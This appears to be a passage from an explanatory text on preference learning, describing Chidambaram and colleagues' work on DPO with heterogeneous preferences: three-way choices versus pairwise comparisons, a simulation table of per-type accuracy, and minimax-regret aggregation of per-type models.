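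Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, allow vectors of any length, including zero, so a voter can be completely indifferent. They also find that one comparison per voter is not enough, so they ask each voter to choose one of three responses rather than make two separate comparisons.

An example with one feature shows why this works. Suppose three responses have the values 1, 0 and −1. In one population, everyone is indifferent, while in the other, half of the voters have θ = 2 and half have θ = −2. Any pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations. When voters choose one of the three responses, the indifferent population picks the middle one a third of the time. The divided population picks it only 12% of the time, because each half usually picks the extreme it prefers.

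The general result comes from econometrics, where researchers have long used the same model to study consumers' choices. It requires that very long voter vectors be sufficiently rare, that the responses' features vary freely in a region around zero, and that the responses a voter sees do not depend on that voter's preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons can identify an individual's vector only if that person answers at least as many varied questions as there are features. They do not bound how many voters the three-way method needs. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where the utilities of the listed candidates follow a joint normal distribution. The averages and correlations of those utilities can be recovered from choices among three candidates but not from pairwise choices.

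Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users who judged phrases from a personality test. The users were of three types, two with exactly opposite vectors, and each answered one question. The training method alternated between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. The table shows how often the best of these models predicted each type's choices.

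| Training data | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices, one model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Pairwise choices, types estimated | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three-way choices, types estimated | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts. But they recovered only a modest part of the benefit of knowing the types, even though the simulated users were designed to be linear.

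After training a model for each type, the developer still has to combine them. Instead of maximising average utility, Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret, where a type's regret is how much it loses compared with having a model trained for it alone. On simulated answers based on opinion polls from four countries, this reduced the largest regret from 3.18, for a single model trained on everyone's answers, to 1.73. This criterion protects small groups as much as large ones, whereas θ̄ weights each group by its size. The method also depends on sorting people into a few distinct types, and the researchers acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously.
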